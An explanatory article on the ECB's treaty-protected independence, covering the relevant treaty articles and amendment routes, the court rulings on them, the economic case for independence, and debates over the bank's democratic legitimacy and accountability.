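# Legitimacy disputes over the treaty-entrenched independence of the European Central Bank

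## What do the EU treaties protect, and who could change them?

The European Central Bank (ECB) conducts monetary policy for the 21 European Union (EU) countries that use the euro. It sets their key interest rates, authorises their banknotes and has at times bought their governments' bonds on a very large scale. Their national central banks carry out most of the operations and, together with the ECB, form the Eurosystem. The Governing Council makes the main decisions. It consists of the six members of the ECB's Executive Board (the president, the vice-president and four others) and the 21 national central bank governors.

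No parliament, government or electorate may tell these 27 people what to do about monetary policy. Many countries have an independent central bank, but the ECB's independence is written into the EU treaties, which can be changed only if every member state consents. For thirty years, courts, politicians and scholars have argued about the bank's legitimacy: why the people its decisions affect should accept its authority, and who may check it.

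Votes on the Governing Council are not allocated by population. *A new member at the table* (Baez Seara and Deyanova, 2026) describes the allocation since Bulgaria adopted the euro on 1 January 2026. The six board members always vote. The governors share 15 votes that rotate monthly, with four going to the five governors from the largest economies and eleven to the other 16. Even the German governor has no vote one month in five. Governors from the smaller economies have none nearly one month in three, so economic size brings a modest advantage. Size matters much more when the national central banks decide as shareholders, for instance on the ECB's capital or profits, because each bank's vote is weighted by its share of that capital. The council usually works by consensus and takes no formal vote.

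### What each provision protects

The EU rests on two main treaties. The Treaty on European Union (TEU) sets out the basic structure, and the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) contains the detailed rules. Most of the articles on monetary policy are in Part Three of the TFEU, *Union Policies and Internal Actions*, and one of the amendment procedures applies only to that part.

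The core protection is Article 130, which imposes two duties. The ECB, the national central banks and the members of their decision-making bodies may not seek or take instructions from EU institutions, governments or "any other body". The EU institutions and governments undertake not to try to influence those members in their work. If a finance minister ordered a rate cut and a governor obeyed, the minister would breach the second duty and the governor the first. In the speech *Central bank independence revisited*, Mersch (2017), then a member of the ECB's Executive Board, called this a double prohibition and a very strong form of independence.

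The article also binds central banks outside the euro. For its *Convergence Report, June 2026*, the ECB compared the laws of the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Sweden with Article 130 and also looked for signs of political pressure on their central banks. The article is narrower than its language suggests, because it covers only the tasks that the treaties themselves confer. The ECB supervises large commercial banks under an ordinary EU regulation, and Mersch concluded that Article 130 does not cover that work. Despite Article 130, the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg (the Court of Justice), which has the final say on EU law under the treaties, can review what the ECB does and what it fails to do.

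Article 127 makes price stability the primary objective. The central banks must also support the general economic policies in the Union "without prejudice" to price stability, which lawyers call the secondary objective. These objectives and the related tasks, such as defining monetary policy and promoting smooth payment systems, make up the ECB's mandate. The article gives no figure for price stability. The ECB chose its own target of 2% inflation, a power that some governments keep for themselves.

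Article 282(3) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020), among the institutional provisions of Part Six, makes the ECB independent in exercising its powers and managing its finances. It also requires governments and EU institutions to respect that independence.

Another safeguard removes the most tempting reason to put pressure on a central bank. Article 123 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016) prohibits the ECB and the national central banks from lending to governments and other public bodies, and from buying debt directly from them. Such funding is usually called monetary financing. The word "directly" has mattered a great deal in court, because the article does not mention bonds that a central bank buys from investors who already hold them.

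The member states also annexed the Statute, the rulebook of the ECB and the national central banks, to the treaties as Protocol No 4, so it has the same legal rank as the treaties. In EUR-Lex's *Statute of the European System of Central Banks* (2016), Article 2 repeats the treaties' objectives, Article 7 the ban on instructions and Article 21 the ban on monetary financing. Other articles add rules on votes, terms of office, dismissal and capital.

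Central bank lawyers distinguish four kinds of independence, and Mersch defined each. Institutional independence means that no outsider may influence the bank's structure, functioning or decisions. Mersch included here the ECB's freedom to set its own strategy and to define price stability numerically. Operational independence, which Mersch called instrument independence, is the freedom to choose the bank's tools, including what it buys, what collateral it accepts and which banks it deals with.

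The rules on personal independence protect individual policymakers. The European Council of national leaders appoints Executive Board members for a single eight-year term, so the prospect of reappointment cannot influence them. Only the Court of Justice can remove a board member early, and only for serious misconduct or because the member no longer meets the conditions of the job. It can act only at the request of the Governing Council or the Executive Board. National central bank governors must have terms of at least five years and similar protection from dismissal. The Statute does not rule out a second term for governors, so they are somewhat more exposed to their governments than board members are.

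Financial independence means that the ECB does not need another body to approve its budget. Only the national central banks subscribe to its capital, which Baez Seara and Deyanova put at €10.8 billion. The Court of Justice has recognised the principle of financial independence in a case about Slovenia's central bank.

### How an amendment would work

Article 48 TEU governs changes to the treaties. Every procedure requires the member states to agree unanimously, according to *Revision of EU treaties*, an official EUR-Lex summary. The procedures differ in how much happens before that agreement.

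The ordinary revision procedure, as the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2020) lays it down, runs as follows:

1. A national government, the European Parliament or the European Commission (the EU's executive) sends a proposal to the Council, where national ministers meet. The Council passes it to the European Council, and the national parliaments receive notice.
2. The European Council consults the Parliament and the Commission, and decides by simple majority whether to examine the proposal. If it would change the monetary institutions, the ECB gives its opinion too.
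3. A convention of national parliamentarians, national leaders, members of the European Parliament and the Commission works out a recommendation by consensus. For a small change the European Council can skip this step if the Parliament consents.
4. A conference of governments settles the text by common accord.
5. Every member state ratifies the text under its own constitution.

If four fifths of the states have ratified after two years and others are having difficulty doing so, the matter returns to the European Council. The leaders can discuss it, but the treaty gives them no power to override the states that have not ratified.

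Simplified revision under Article 48(6) requires neither the convention nor the conference. The European Council adopts the amendment unanimously after consulting the Parliament, the Commission and, for institutional changes in the monetary area, the ECB. Every member state must then approve the decision under its own constitution. The amendment may change only Part Three of the TFEU and may not increase the EU's powers. Another simplified route, in Article 48(7), can move the Council from unanimous to majority voting or change the procedure for making a law, but it cannot alter what Article 130 prohibits.

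Simplified revision is limited to Part Three, so it can amend Article 130, the best-known guarantee of the ECB's independence, but not Article 282, which is in Part Six. It cannot amend the Statute either, because the Statute is a protocol and, as Böttner (2016) notes in *The Treaty Amendment Procedures and the Relationship between Article 31(3) TEU*, the simplified procedures of Article 48 do not apply to protocols.

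| Provision | Content | Location | Lightest route that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFEU Article 123 | Ban on monetary financing | Part Three | Simplified revision |
| TFEU Article 127 | Objectives and tasks | Part Three | Simplified revision |
| TFEU Article 130 | Ban on instructions | Part Three | Simplified revision |
| TFEU Article 282 | Independence in powers and finances | Part Six | Ordinary revision |
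| Statute Articles 2, 7, 11, 14.2 and 21 | Objectives, instructions, terms of office and dismissal, monetary financing | Protocol No 4 | Ordinary revision |
| Statute Article 10.2 | Votes on the Governing Council | Protocol No 4 | Unanimous decision of the European Council, then approval by every state |
| Statute Articles 17, 18, 19.1 and others on a closed list | Operations, minimum reserves, statistics, accounts, staff | Protocol No 4 | EU legislation |

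If all the governments agreed to delete Article 130 by the shorter route, Article 282(3) would still declare the ECB independent in the exercise of its powers, and Article 7 of the Statute would still contain the full ban on instructions. Article 7 opens with the words "In accordance with Article 130", so a lawyer could argue that it falls with that article, but Article 282(3) has no such opening. The bans in Article 123 and the objectives in Article 127 are also duplicated outside Part Three. Ending the ECB's independence would therefore require the ordinary procedure.

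Only the provisions in the bottom row of the table can be changed by ordinary legislation. Article 129(3) TFEU lists sixteen articles or parts of articles of the Statute that the European Parliament and the Council can amend this way, either on a recommendation from the ECB or on a proposal from the Commission after the ECB has given its view. No single state can veto these amendments. When the Commission makes the proposal, a majority in the Council requires 55% of the states with 65% of the EU's population.

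Most of the articles on the list cover administrative matters, but Article 18 empowers the ECB to buy and sell securities in the markets. On paper, a parliamentary majority and a qualified majority of governments could therefore narrow the bank's power to buy bonds even if the bank objected, which makes operational independence the least entrenched of the four kinds. The Governing Council could respond by using Article 20, which is not on the list and lets it adopt other monetary methods by a two-thirds vote. The Court of Justice would also have to decide at what point a law narrowing the bank's powers infringed Articles 130 and 282.

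### The change to Article 136

The member states have used simplified revision for the euro once, and the episode gives a fair idea of what an amendment takes. During the debt crisis, the euro countries wanted a permanent fund that could lend to states in trouble, which became the European Stability Mechanism, and they wanted the treaty to confirm that they could create it. The European Council described the early steps in its decision of 25 March 2011. The leaders agreed in October 2010 that they needed a limited treaty change, and Belgium submitted the proposal on 16 December. The ECB gave its opinion on 17 March 2011, and the European Parliament backed a resolution on the draft by 494 votes to 100, according to Parltrack, a website that follows its proceedings. The decision that the leaders adopted on 25 March added two sentences to Article 136 TFEU.

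So far the change had taken just over three months. National approval took another two years. The dates are in *European Council Decision amending Article 136*, a record in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. Slovenia approved first, on 17 October 2011. The leaders had aimed for the change to take effect on 1 January 2013, and by then 26 of the 27 member states had approved it. The change could not take effect until the Czech Republic, which did not use the euro and had no part in the fund, approved it on 23 April 2013. The two sentences became law on 1 May, more than 28 months after the Belgian proposal.

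In April 2012 Thomas Pringle, a member of the Irish parliament, argued in the Irish courts that the leaders had chosen the wrong procedure for the amendment. Ireland's Supreme Court referred the question to the Court of Justice, whose judgment of 27 November 2012 is on BAILII, a free law database. Ten governments, the European Council and the Commission argued that the Court had little or no power to examine a treaty amendment. The Court held that it must verify that the leaders followed the procedure, that the amendment concerns Part Three alone and entails no change to any other part of the treaties, and that it gives the EU no new powers. It found that the two-sentence amendment met these conditions. Loans to states in difficulty were economic policy, so the amendment did not affect the EU's exclusive power over monetary policy, which is set out in Part One. An amendment that encroached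 on that power would have required the ordinary procedure.

A government that tried to rewrite Article 130 through the simplified procedure would face the same test. A clause that let finance ministers instruct the ECB would contradict Article 282(3), which is in another part of the treaties. On the reasoning in *Pringle*, an amendment that changes another part in substance needs the ordinary procedure. The Court has never had to decide such a case.

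The change to Article 136 was easy because the leaders all wanted it, they were under market pressure, and, in Böttner's reading, the new text only confirmed a power the states already had. An amendment that weakened the ECB would divide the governments from the start. Any one government could block it in the European Council, and any national parliament whose approval is constitutionally required could block it afterwards.

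### Central banks under ordinary statute

Other central banks owe their independence to laws that a national legislature can rewrite. The US Congress created the Federal Reserve through a 1913 act, which it can amend like any other, with a majority in both houses and the president's signature. It amended the act in 1977 to make maximum employment and stable prices goals of the Federal Reserve. Changing the ECB's objectives in a comparable way would require all 27 EU member states to agree.

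In Britain, the Bank of England Act 1998 lets the Bank set interest rates, but the government chooses the inflation target. The act also lets the Treasury direct the Bank on monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances, subject to Parliament's approval.

Germany's Bundesbank before the euro is the most useful comparison, because many people regarded it as the most independent central bank in Europe. The Bundesbank Act of 1957 freed it from government instructions, but a simple majority in the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, could have changed the act. The German constitution required the country to have a central bank but did not mention central bank independence until 1992, when an amendment prepared the way for the ECB. The government could also delay a Bundesbank decision by up to two weeks.

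Critics and insiders agree that the ECB's independence is unusually well protected, but they disagree about whether this is good. In *The Monetary Interregnum*, an essay critical of central bank independence, Çınar considers the ECB far better insulated from elected institutions than any national central bank. Schnabel, a member of the ECB's Executive Board, says in the speech *The Quiet Erosion of Central Bank Independence* that the bank's autonomy is "uniquely fortified by an international treaty".

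A legislature's power to change a central bank's law matters even when unused, because it gives the bank a reason to keep the majority tolerably content and gives economists and politicians who dislike its policy somewhere to take their complaints. The ECB's critics in a national parliament have no equivalent. Legal protection has limits, though. The Asset's *ECB head urges central banks to safeguard independence* reports ECB president Christine Lagarde as saying that no legal framework can preserve independence once public finances become unsustainable. Even with the protection of Article 130, a bank that must keep rates low to save a government from default is not meaningfully independent.

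### Legal terms in the disputes

With amendment so hard, most quarrels over the ECB have gone to court, and they turn on a few legal ideas.

The EU and its institutions have only the powers that the member states gave them in the treaties. This rule, called conferral, is in Article 5 TEU. An institution that goes beyond its powers acts ultra vires. For the ECB the boundary is hard to draw. The states gave the EU exclusive power over the euro area's monetary policy but largely kept economic policy for themselves, and the TFEU does not define monetary policy, as the Court of Justice observed in *Pringle*. Buying a government's bonds, for example, can look like either monetary or economic policy.

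Proportionality is a test of how an institution uses a power it already has. A court asks whether the measure is suitable for its aim, whether it is necessary or a milder one would do, and whether its benefits justify its drawbacks. For a bond-buying programme meant to raise inflation, the last question covers the effects on savers, house prices and government budgets. Judges differ widely over how closely to examine such effects when an expert body made the decision.

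Private citizens can rarely sue the ECB directly over its monetary policy. They usually go to a national court, as Pringle did over the treaty change, and argue there that an EU act is invalid. Under EU law the national court cannot declare the act invalid itself, so it suspends the case and sends questions to the Court of Justice, which rules on the act's validity or meaning. The national court then decides the case in light of that ruling. This procedure, the preliminary reference under Article 267 TFEU, depends on national judges accepting the Court's rulings. The German Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe, which reviews whether German participation in the EU respects the German constitution, has reserved the right to reject them.

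The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which rests on citizens' participation and consent, from output legitimacy, which rests on good results. An elected parliament can claim input legitimacy even when it governs badly. The ECB's input legitimacy comes largely from a treaty that the member states ratified decades ago and from elected politicians' limited role in appointments, so its defenders have relied heavily on output legitimacy, above all on stable prices.

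## Why was the ECB placed beyond the reach of legislatures, and is the consent of 1992 enough?

The governments that signed the Maastricht Treaty on 7 February 1992 expected an independent central bank to earn its authority by keeping prices stable. Most industrial countries had experienced high inflation in the 1970s. The US Federal Reserve brought inflation down by raising interest rates as high as 20% in 1980, but this drove the world economy into a deep recession. The independent central banks of West Germany and Switzerland had a better record. De Boer and van 't Klooster (2020) recount in *The ECB, the courts and the issue of democratic legitimacy after Weiss* that policymakers concluded elected governments had made a technical error by trying to push output above what the economy could sustain, which made prices rise ever faster.

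In his speech *The monetary policy of the ECB*, Issing (1999), who had moved from the Bundesbank's board to the ECB's, attributed the treaty's emphasis on independence and price stability to the inflation of those years. Bargaining also mattered, because Germany, the Netherlands and others would not have accepted a monetary union without a highly independent central bank, as van der Sluis (2025) notes in *Who needs accountability?*.

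### Why governments break promises about inflation

The economic case for independence is meant to apply even when politicians are competent and honest. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that a sensible government can have good reason to abandon a policy it sincerely announced, which economists call time inconsistency. Robert Barro and David Gordon later used game theory to work out what this means for inflation.

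Suppose unemployment is 6% whenever inflation matches what people expect. Each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one point, because employers have fixed wages in advance and the inflation makes labour cheaper. The government wants 4% unemployment and no inflation. It measures the damage by squaring the distance from each goal and adding the squares.

| Situation | Inflation | Unemployment | Damage |
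|---|---|---|---|
| People believe a promise of zero inflation, and the government keeps it | 0% | 6% | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| People believe the promise, and the government breaks it | 1% | 5% | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| People expect the government to do what suits it | 2% | 6% | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| An independent central banker gives inflation four times the weight | 0.5% | 6% | 4 + 0.25 = 4.25 |

A government that people trust does best by creating 1% inflation, but people can work this out. If they expect 1%, the government's best choice is 1.5%, and expectations keep rising until they reach 2%. At that point a further surprise would do more harm than good, so the government delivers the 2% that everyone expects. Unemployment is back at 6%, and the damage is twice what it would be if the government could bind itself.

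Kenneth Rogoff proposed handing monetary policy to an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. The last row of the table shows this case, in which the damage, by the government's own measure, is almost as low as when the promise is kept. Such a banker may do less to stabilise the economy after a shock, a drawback that Rogoff recognised and that Thiele notes in *The Independence of the ECB* (2018). Rogoff therefore wanted a banker who was conservative about inflation, but not excessively so.

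The arrangement fails if the government can overrule the banker whenever it is tempted to, because people will expect it to do so. On this reasoning, independence is more credible the harder it is to revoke, which is an argument for putting it in a treaty.

### One currency, many governments

Sharing a currency strengthens the temptation to inflate. Unexpected inflation reduces the real value of a government's debt. A heavily indebted government with its own currency must weigh this gain against the harm to its own citizens, but in a currency union much of the harm falls on people in other countries. Buiter (1999), a supporter of the single currency, pointed out in *Alice in Euroland* that earlier unions had often broken up because one member suddenly needed revenue from issuing money, for example in wartime. The treaty's bans on monetary financing and on taking over another state's debts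 address the same danger.

It was also hard to say which legislature should have supervised the bank. If each national parliament had kept power over it, each would have had a say over other countries' money. If the bank's independence had rested on an ordinary European law, a majority of governments could have amended it, and Germany might have been outvoted. Putting that independence in a treaty removed the risk, because treaty changes require unanimity.

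### A technical task

A democracy needs a justification for handing such power to officials whom voters cannot remove. The one given at the time depended on a particular view of what central bankers do, which de Boer and van 't Klooster call the monetarist paradigm.

On this view, monetary policy cannot raise output or employment for long. Keeping prices stable therefore does not reduce employment in the long run, and politicians have no lasting conflict between the two goals to settle. The central bank has one main instrument, the short-term interest rate, and at any time only one level of that rate will keep the economy on its sustainable path. Finding that level is a technical job that leaves little discretion. The legislature makes the political choice when it writes the mandate. Afterwards the bank only needs to explain how it has pursued its objective, while the courts make sure it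 stays within its powers.

The central banker Otmar Issing told a London audience in 1999 that policy decisions rested partly on "personal interpretations of reality", and that this was why people sometimes called central banking an art. Such judgement need not be political, but a central bank must choose how quickly to reduce inflation, and that choice affects how many people lose their jobs in the meantime. The claim that the ECB's discretion had outgrown its mandate became central to later disputes.

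### The Maastricht judgment

The Bundestag approved the Maastricht Treaty on 2 December 1992 with 543 of 568 votes, and the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, approved it unanimously. Manfred Brunner, a former European Commission official, and four Green members of the European Parliament challenged the approval in the Federal Constitutional Court. The court's ruling of 12 October 1993 (*BVerfGE 89, 155*), usually called the Maastricht judgment, is still the starting point for German arguments about the ECB.

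To bring a constitutional complaint, a German citizen must show that a law may violate an individual right, not just that it seems unconstitutional. Brunner relied on the right to vote in Bundestag elections under Article 38 of the constitution, and the court accepted the argument. It held that this right includes more than casting a ballot, because voters also help legitimise public power and influence how the state uses it. If the Bundestag gave away too many of its powers, the vote would lose its meaning. Article 79(3) protects the core of democracy even against constitutional amendments, so a transfer that weakened the vote enough to violate that core would be unlawful, however large the majority that approved it. The Greens had asked for a referendum, but the court dismissed their complaints as inadmissible.

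The right to vote gave any German voter a way to challenge a transfer of power to Europe. It also imposed two conditions on such transfers. The Bundestag had to keep substantial powers, and the treaty had to define the transferred powers clearly enough for the Bundestag to know what it was approving. European measures outside those powers would not be binding in Germany.

The ECB was the hardest part of the treaty to reconcile with this reasoning. The judges acknowledged that its independence removed almost all of the voters' influence over monetary policy, an essential field that affects individual freedom and public finances. The purpose was to keep interest groups and politicians seeking re-election from controlling the currency. The 1992 amendment to the German constitution permitted the transfer of monetary powers to a European central bank that was independent and committed above all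 to price stability. But even an amendment may not violate the core of democracy, so the court still had to explain why this one was acceptable.

The court's argument was empirical. It held that independent central bankers protect a currency's value more reliably than governments and parliaments do, because politicians need money for their plans and must keep their supporters happy in the short term. It considered this tested in Germany and scientifically proven. Because it saw stable money as the basis for public budgets and people's economic plans, the court accepted a "modification" of the democratic principle.

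The Bundesbank earned its reputation under an ordinary law, which the German parliament could have amended. Its record is evidence for independence, but the court needed evidence that stable prices require independence that no legislature can revoke, and the record does not provide it.

The court limited its approval. The exception could not extend to other fields of policy. The monetary union had to be a "stability community", and if it failed to maintain stability it would depart from the treaty Germany had approved. The treaty did not rule out leaving as a last resort, and Germany could end its membership of the Union by revoking its consent. Helmut Schlesinger, the Bundesbank's president, had testified that a monetary union could last only together with a political union. The judges replied that whether to start without one was a political decision that politicians would have to answer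 for.

The German Federal Government welcomed the ruling as a "pleasing confirmation" of its policies in *Constitutional Reservations against Maastricht Dismissed* (1993). Germany deposited its ratification the day after the ruling, and the treaty took effect on 1 November.

The limits proved hard for citizens to enforce. Before the euro began, several Germans complained that their government was not insisting that the entry conditions be strictly met. The Federal Constitutional Court (1998) held that owning money does not entitle a person to have the decision to join reviewed through a constitutional complaint. It left that decision to the government and parliament.

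### Justification by task

As Thiele describes it, German legal theory requires that public officials can trace their appointment back to the people and that elected institutions determine the content of what public bodies do. An independent central bank does not meet the second requirement. A more detailed statute can only partly make up for this, because some discretion is unavoidable. Most German scholars still accept the bank's independence because they think a central bank cannot be asked to secure stable prices without the status it needs to succeed. Thiele calls this "justification by task".

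The argument depends on a link between independence and low inflation that economists dispute. Early studies found that countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation. Bernd Hayo and Carsten Hefeker objected that a society's aversion to inflation could explain both, since a society that hates inflation will tend to have stable prices and be more willing to tolerate an independent central bank. John Taylor argued that following clear rules matters more than a bank's institutional position.

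Thiele has a good reply to Taylor, since no rule fits every situation and someone must still interpret it. The reply to Hayo and Hefeker is weaker. Thiele suggests that if they are right, independence is at worst useless, but they do not accept that it is harmless, because politicians cannot correct the bank's decisions once it has taken them. Thiele concludes only that the link is "at least defensible" and that a society choosing independence is not being irrational. This may be enough for a legislature that can reverse its choice, but it is much less than the proof on which the court relied in 1993.

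The justification also covers only monetary policy, so many German lawyers read the ECB's mandate restrictively. They accept the secondary objective only if it remains clearly subordinate to price stability, and they are reluctant to give the bank formal responsibility for financial stability. The bank cannot appeal to its expertise either. Thiele argues that government by experts would eventually abolish democracy, and that experts disagree in any case, as the quarrels between German economists and the ECB show.

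### Does ratification settle the matter?

The ECB can be defended without relying on economics, because the member states approved the treaty through their own democratic procedures and the bank's independence was publicly known. While on the ECB's Executive Board, Issing claimed a "robust degree of democratic legitimacy" for the bank because fifteen governments had concluded the treaty containing the bank's objective, according to the Institute of Economic Affairs' *European Central Bank Has Democratic Legitimacy, Says Issing*.

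Van der Sluis, a constitutional lawyer at Maastricht University, makes the most developed version of this argument. Many scholars hold that creating an independent bank cannot by itself legitimise what the bank does later, so the bank must also be accountable to elected politicians. *Accountability of central banks*, a 1999 article, typifies this view when it argues that a one-time act of legitimation cannot replace mechanisms of democratic accountability. Van der Sluis calls such demands "paternalistic" because the parliaments that ratified the treaty knew that the ECB would answer only weakly to the European Parliament and deliberately chose this. Scholars who insist on more control are putting their own preference in place of that decision. They also have no legal rule to point to, since the EU treaties mention accountability only twice, both times in connection with national politicians.

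The argument is stronger for the ECB than for an agency created by a bare majority, because all twelve original states ratified the treaty and every later member accepted it on joining. Van der Sluis claims only that critics of the bank must challenge the democratic legitimacy of the treaties themselves.

Buiter argued in 1999 that a vote on Maastricht was a "take-it-or-leave it" vote on an enormous document that also covered matters such as citizenship and foreign policy. He would have voted for it even though he believed the ECB's design needed major changes. A yes vote is therefore poor evidence of what voters thought about the central bank. Support was also narrow in France, where 51% of voters approved the treaty in September 1992. Danish voters rejected it that June and accepted it the following May, after their government had secured the right to stay out of the single currency. Neither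 Danish vote offered a choice of a different design for the central bank.

A more serious objection is that many of today's voters had no say in the treaty. In Germany, nobody now under 54 could vote in the 1990 election, which produced the Bundestag that approved it. Old laws bind young people everywhere, but a parliament can normally repeal them, so its decision to keep them is some evidence of continuing consent. There is no such evidence for the ECB's independence, because changing it requires unanimity and ratification by 27 states, and it could therefore survive even if a large majority wanted to change it. The later treaties and accessions add little evidence of consent, because they too had to be accepted or rejected as a whole.

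Defenders can reply that constitutions are meant to be hard to change, and that a commitment any new majority could cancel would not solve the time-inconsistency problem. De Boer and van 't Klooster agree that a government binding itself is not inherently undemocratic. But most constitutions bind legislatures to protect rights or democracy itself, whereas the ECB's mandate fixes the aim of an economic policy. Van der Sluis acknowledges this difficulty, calling it "over-constitutionalization", and cites the lawyer Gareth Davies, who argues that powers tied by treaty to a single purpose frustrate genuine political debate. The problem is acute for monetary policy because the power is exclusive to the EU, so no national parliament can use it for another purpose.

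Leaving is the remaining way for a country to withdraw its consent. The German court relied on this possibility, but the treaties contain no procedure for giving up the euro while staying in the EU. Buiter thought a determined country could do it anyway, but that legal and financial chaos would follow. Because leaving would be so disruptive, a country's decision to stay is weak evidence that its people are content with the ECB.

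The consent of 1992 is a good justification for creating an independent bank and giving it a narrow task. It is a weaker justification for keeping the arrangement indefinitely, and weaker still for choices that nobody was considering when the parliaments voted.

### Buiter and Issing

Buiter's criticism was uncomfortable for the ECB because he supported both the euro and central bank independence. He was then a member of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets British interest rates, and he accepted that independence was a useful commitment device. But he argued that unelected experts could make such decisions in a democracy only if they were accountable to the public and its representatives. He called legitimacy the ECB's "Achilles heel" and wanted the bank to publish its inflation forecast, the minutes of Governing Council meetings and the votes of individual members.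 The central banks of Britain, the United States and Japan published individual votes within about two months of each meeting.

Issing replied in June with *The Eurosystem* (1999), a pamphlet subtitled *Transparent and Accountable or Willem in Euroland*, and returned to the subject in the London speech that October. He argued that if votes became public, national governments and lobbies would put pressure on their governors, and discussion would become less frank. The ECB had published a numerical definition of price stability, so anyone could check its performance against the official inflation figures. The president also explained each decision at a press conference and answered questions. On the forecast, Issing argued that no single set of numbers could summarise the judgement behind a decision.

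Buiter had the stronger argument on voting records. Because 17 council members and their staff would know the votes, national leaders would learn them "within five minutes". Secrecy would hide the votes only from the public and from the parliaments that were supposed to hold the governors to account, and a governor who had given in to pressure would never have to explain it. Buiter noted that the Belgian governor had leaked the votes as early as February 1999. Nor was it possible yet to judge the bank by its results, because it had a record of about two months. Without the forecast, nobody could tell whether even a good inflation figure was luck.

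Issing's worry about national pressure was still reasonable, since governors can seek reappointment and a government that only suspects disloyalty has less to act on than one with a published record. The exchange also suffered because its central term, democratic accountability, was vague. De Haan and Eijffinger (2000) complained in *The Democratic Accountability of the European Central Bank* that Buiter never defined it very precisely. Jones (1999) called the exchange a "pamphleteering skirmish" in the newspaper *European Voice*.

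The ECB could publish its votes, minutes and forecasts without a treaty change, and Buiter thought the Governing Council could do it overnight. Critics therefore had to persuade the bank itself. When a member of the European Parliament asked in January 1999 whether the bank would reconsider its plan to keep the minutes closed for 16 years, its president, Wim Duisenberg, said no. Buiter's other remedies required a treaty amendment. They included a Governing Council of at most nine members and an outside body that could make binding recommendations about the bank's procedures. The council has since grown from 17 members to 27, and the member states have never created the outside body.

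## Whom does the ECB answer to?

The ECB would have answered to the outside body that Buiter wanted. To work out whom it answers to now, political scientists usually use principal-agent theory, which economists developed to study relationships such as employment. A principal gives an agent a task to carry out on the principal's behalf. If the principal dislikes the results, it can instruct, replace or overrule the agent.

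The agent usually knows more about the work than the principal does. Elgie (2002), in *The Politics of the European Central Bank*, describes two ways this can go wrong. Shirking means the agent knowingly departs from what the principal wants. Slippage can occur even when everyone in the agency acts in good faith, because the way the agency makes decisions leads to an outcome the principal does not want. For example, a council of 27 people looking for consensus might settle on an interest rate that none of them thought best.

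Principals can protect themselves before delegating by writing a precise mandate and choosing suitable people. Afterwards they can monitor the agent and impose sanctions. Political scientists call hearings, reports and audits "police patrols", because the principal inspects the agent's work directly. With a "fire alarm", the principal waits for others, such as citizens or companies, to complain. Neither kind of monitoring achieves much unless the principal can act on what it learns.

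### The candidates

Several groups have a claim to be the ECB's principal, and each holds some of a principal's powers.

| Candidate | Instruct | Question | Appoint | Dismiss over policy | Change the law | Overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member states | No | Receive the annual report | Board members jointly, and each euro country its own governor | No | Yes, if all agree | Only by changing the treaties |
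| European Parliament | No | Yes | Non-binding opinion on board members | No | Parts of the Statute, with the Council | No |
| Council and Eurogroup | No | In meetings, without a vote | Council recommends board members | No | Parts of the Statute, with the Parliament | No |
| National parliaments | No | If the bank agrees to come | In some countries, a say over the governor | No | Can block a treaty change | No |
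| People or peoples of Europe | No | By letter | Only through those they elect | No | In some countries, by referendum on a treaty | No |

None of the bodies the ECB might answer to has all the powers needed to control it. Combining their powers would not change this, because Article 130 forbids all of them to give the bank instructions. The Court of Justice can annul an ECB decision, but it only applies the law and has no monetary policy of its own for the bank to carry out.

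The member states have the strongest claim, since they wrote the mandate and can rewrite it. Fontan and Howarth (2021), in *The European Central Bank and the German Constitutional Court*, describe them as a collective principal. In principal-agent theory, changing the mandate is the most powerful control, but changing the ECB's mandate requires unanimity. Elgie called this the "nuclear option", a phrase borrowed from the political scientist Mark Pollack. The threat is hardly credible because the measure is so drastic, and Elgie expected financial markets to react badly as soon as governments began the process. Dezernat Zukunft, a German think tank, counts 68 political bodies that would have to consent to a new mandate.

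*Maastricht Overcome* (Högenauer and Mendes, 2025) notes that politicians in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand define the central bank's concrete goal or negotiate it with the bank. This makes the bank easier to oversee, because it decides only how to reach the goal. The ECB, by contrast, has wide discretion to interpret its own mandate, and Högenauer and Mendes conclude that it has in effect acquired some freedom over its goals as well.

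Finance ministers meet in the Council, and those from euro countries also meet separately in an informal body called the Eurogroup. Van der Sluis points out that the treaty allows the Council's president and a member of the Commission to take part in Governing Council meetings. Neither can vote, but the Council's president may submit a motion for discussion.

Ministers may still have some influence. From January to March 1999 the German finance minister, Oskar Lafontaine, tried publicly but unsuccessfully to change the ECB's policy. He resigned in March, and the bank cut interest rates in April. When a reporter asked whether the bank had met governments halfway, its president, Wim Duisenberg, said he did not have "that much difficulty" with the reporter's words. Elgie inferred that discreet conversation could achieve more than a public clash. One rate cut is weak evidence, because the bank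 may have had economic reasons for it. If ministers do influence the bank in private, voters cannot tell whom to hold responsible.

National parliaments have even less access. The ECB sends them its annual report, and its officials sometimes appear before them, but only as a gesture of goodwill. Fontan and Howarth cite research that found that visits by Mario Draghi, the ECB's president from 2011 to 2019, were largely ceremonial. The French politicians Jacques Chirac and Valéry Giscard d'Estaing once proposed a larger role for national parliaments. The European Parliament rejected both men's ideas, perhaps to protect its own new rights, according to Fromage and Ibrido's *The 'Banking Dialogue' as a model to improve parliamentary involvement* (2018).

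### The Monetary Dialogue

The European Parliament questions the ECB more than anyone else does, although the national parliaments were the ones that delegated power to the bank when they ratified the Maastricht Treaty.

Article 284(3) TFEU requires the ECB's president to present an annual report, which the European Parliament may debate, and allows the Parliament's committees to hear the president and other board members. From these brief provisions the two institutions developed the Monetary Dialogue, in which the president appears before the economic affairs committee four times a year. During the Maastricht negotiations the Parliament had asked for only two regular appearances. Members of the Parliament also send written questions, which the bank answers in writing.

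The bank can listen to all this without changing its conduct. Fromage and Ibrido use a common definition of accountability, in which an institution must explain its conduct to a forum, the forum can question and judge it, and the institution may face consequences. They find that the ECB meets all of these conditions except the last. In 2014, for example, the Parliament passed a resolution criticising the bank's role in the Troika, the group of institutions that oversaw rescue loans to euro countries. The bank dismissed the criticism and stayed in the group. Even Positive Money's *The US vs. the Eurozone* (2025), a campaign article that urges the Parliament to use its annual resolution on the ECB more boldly, describes the content of these resolutions as suggestions.

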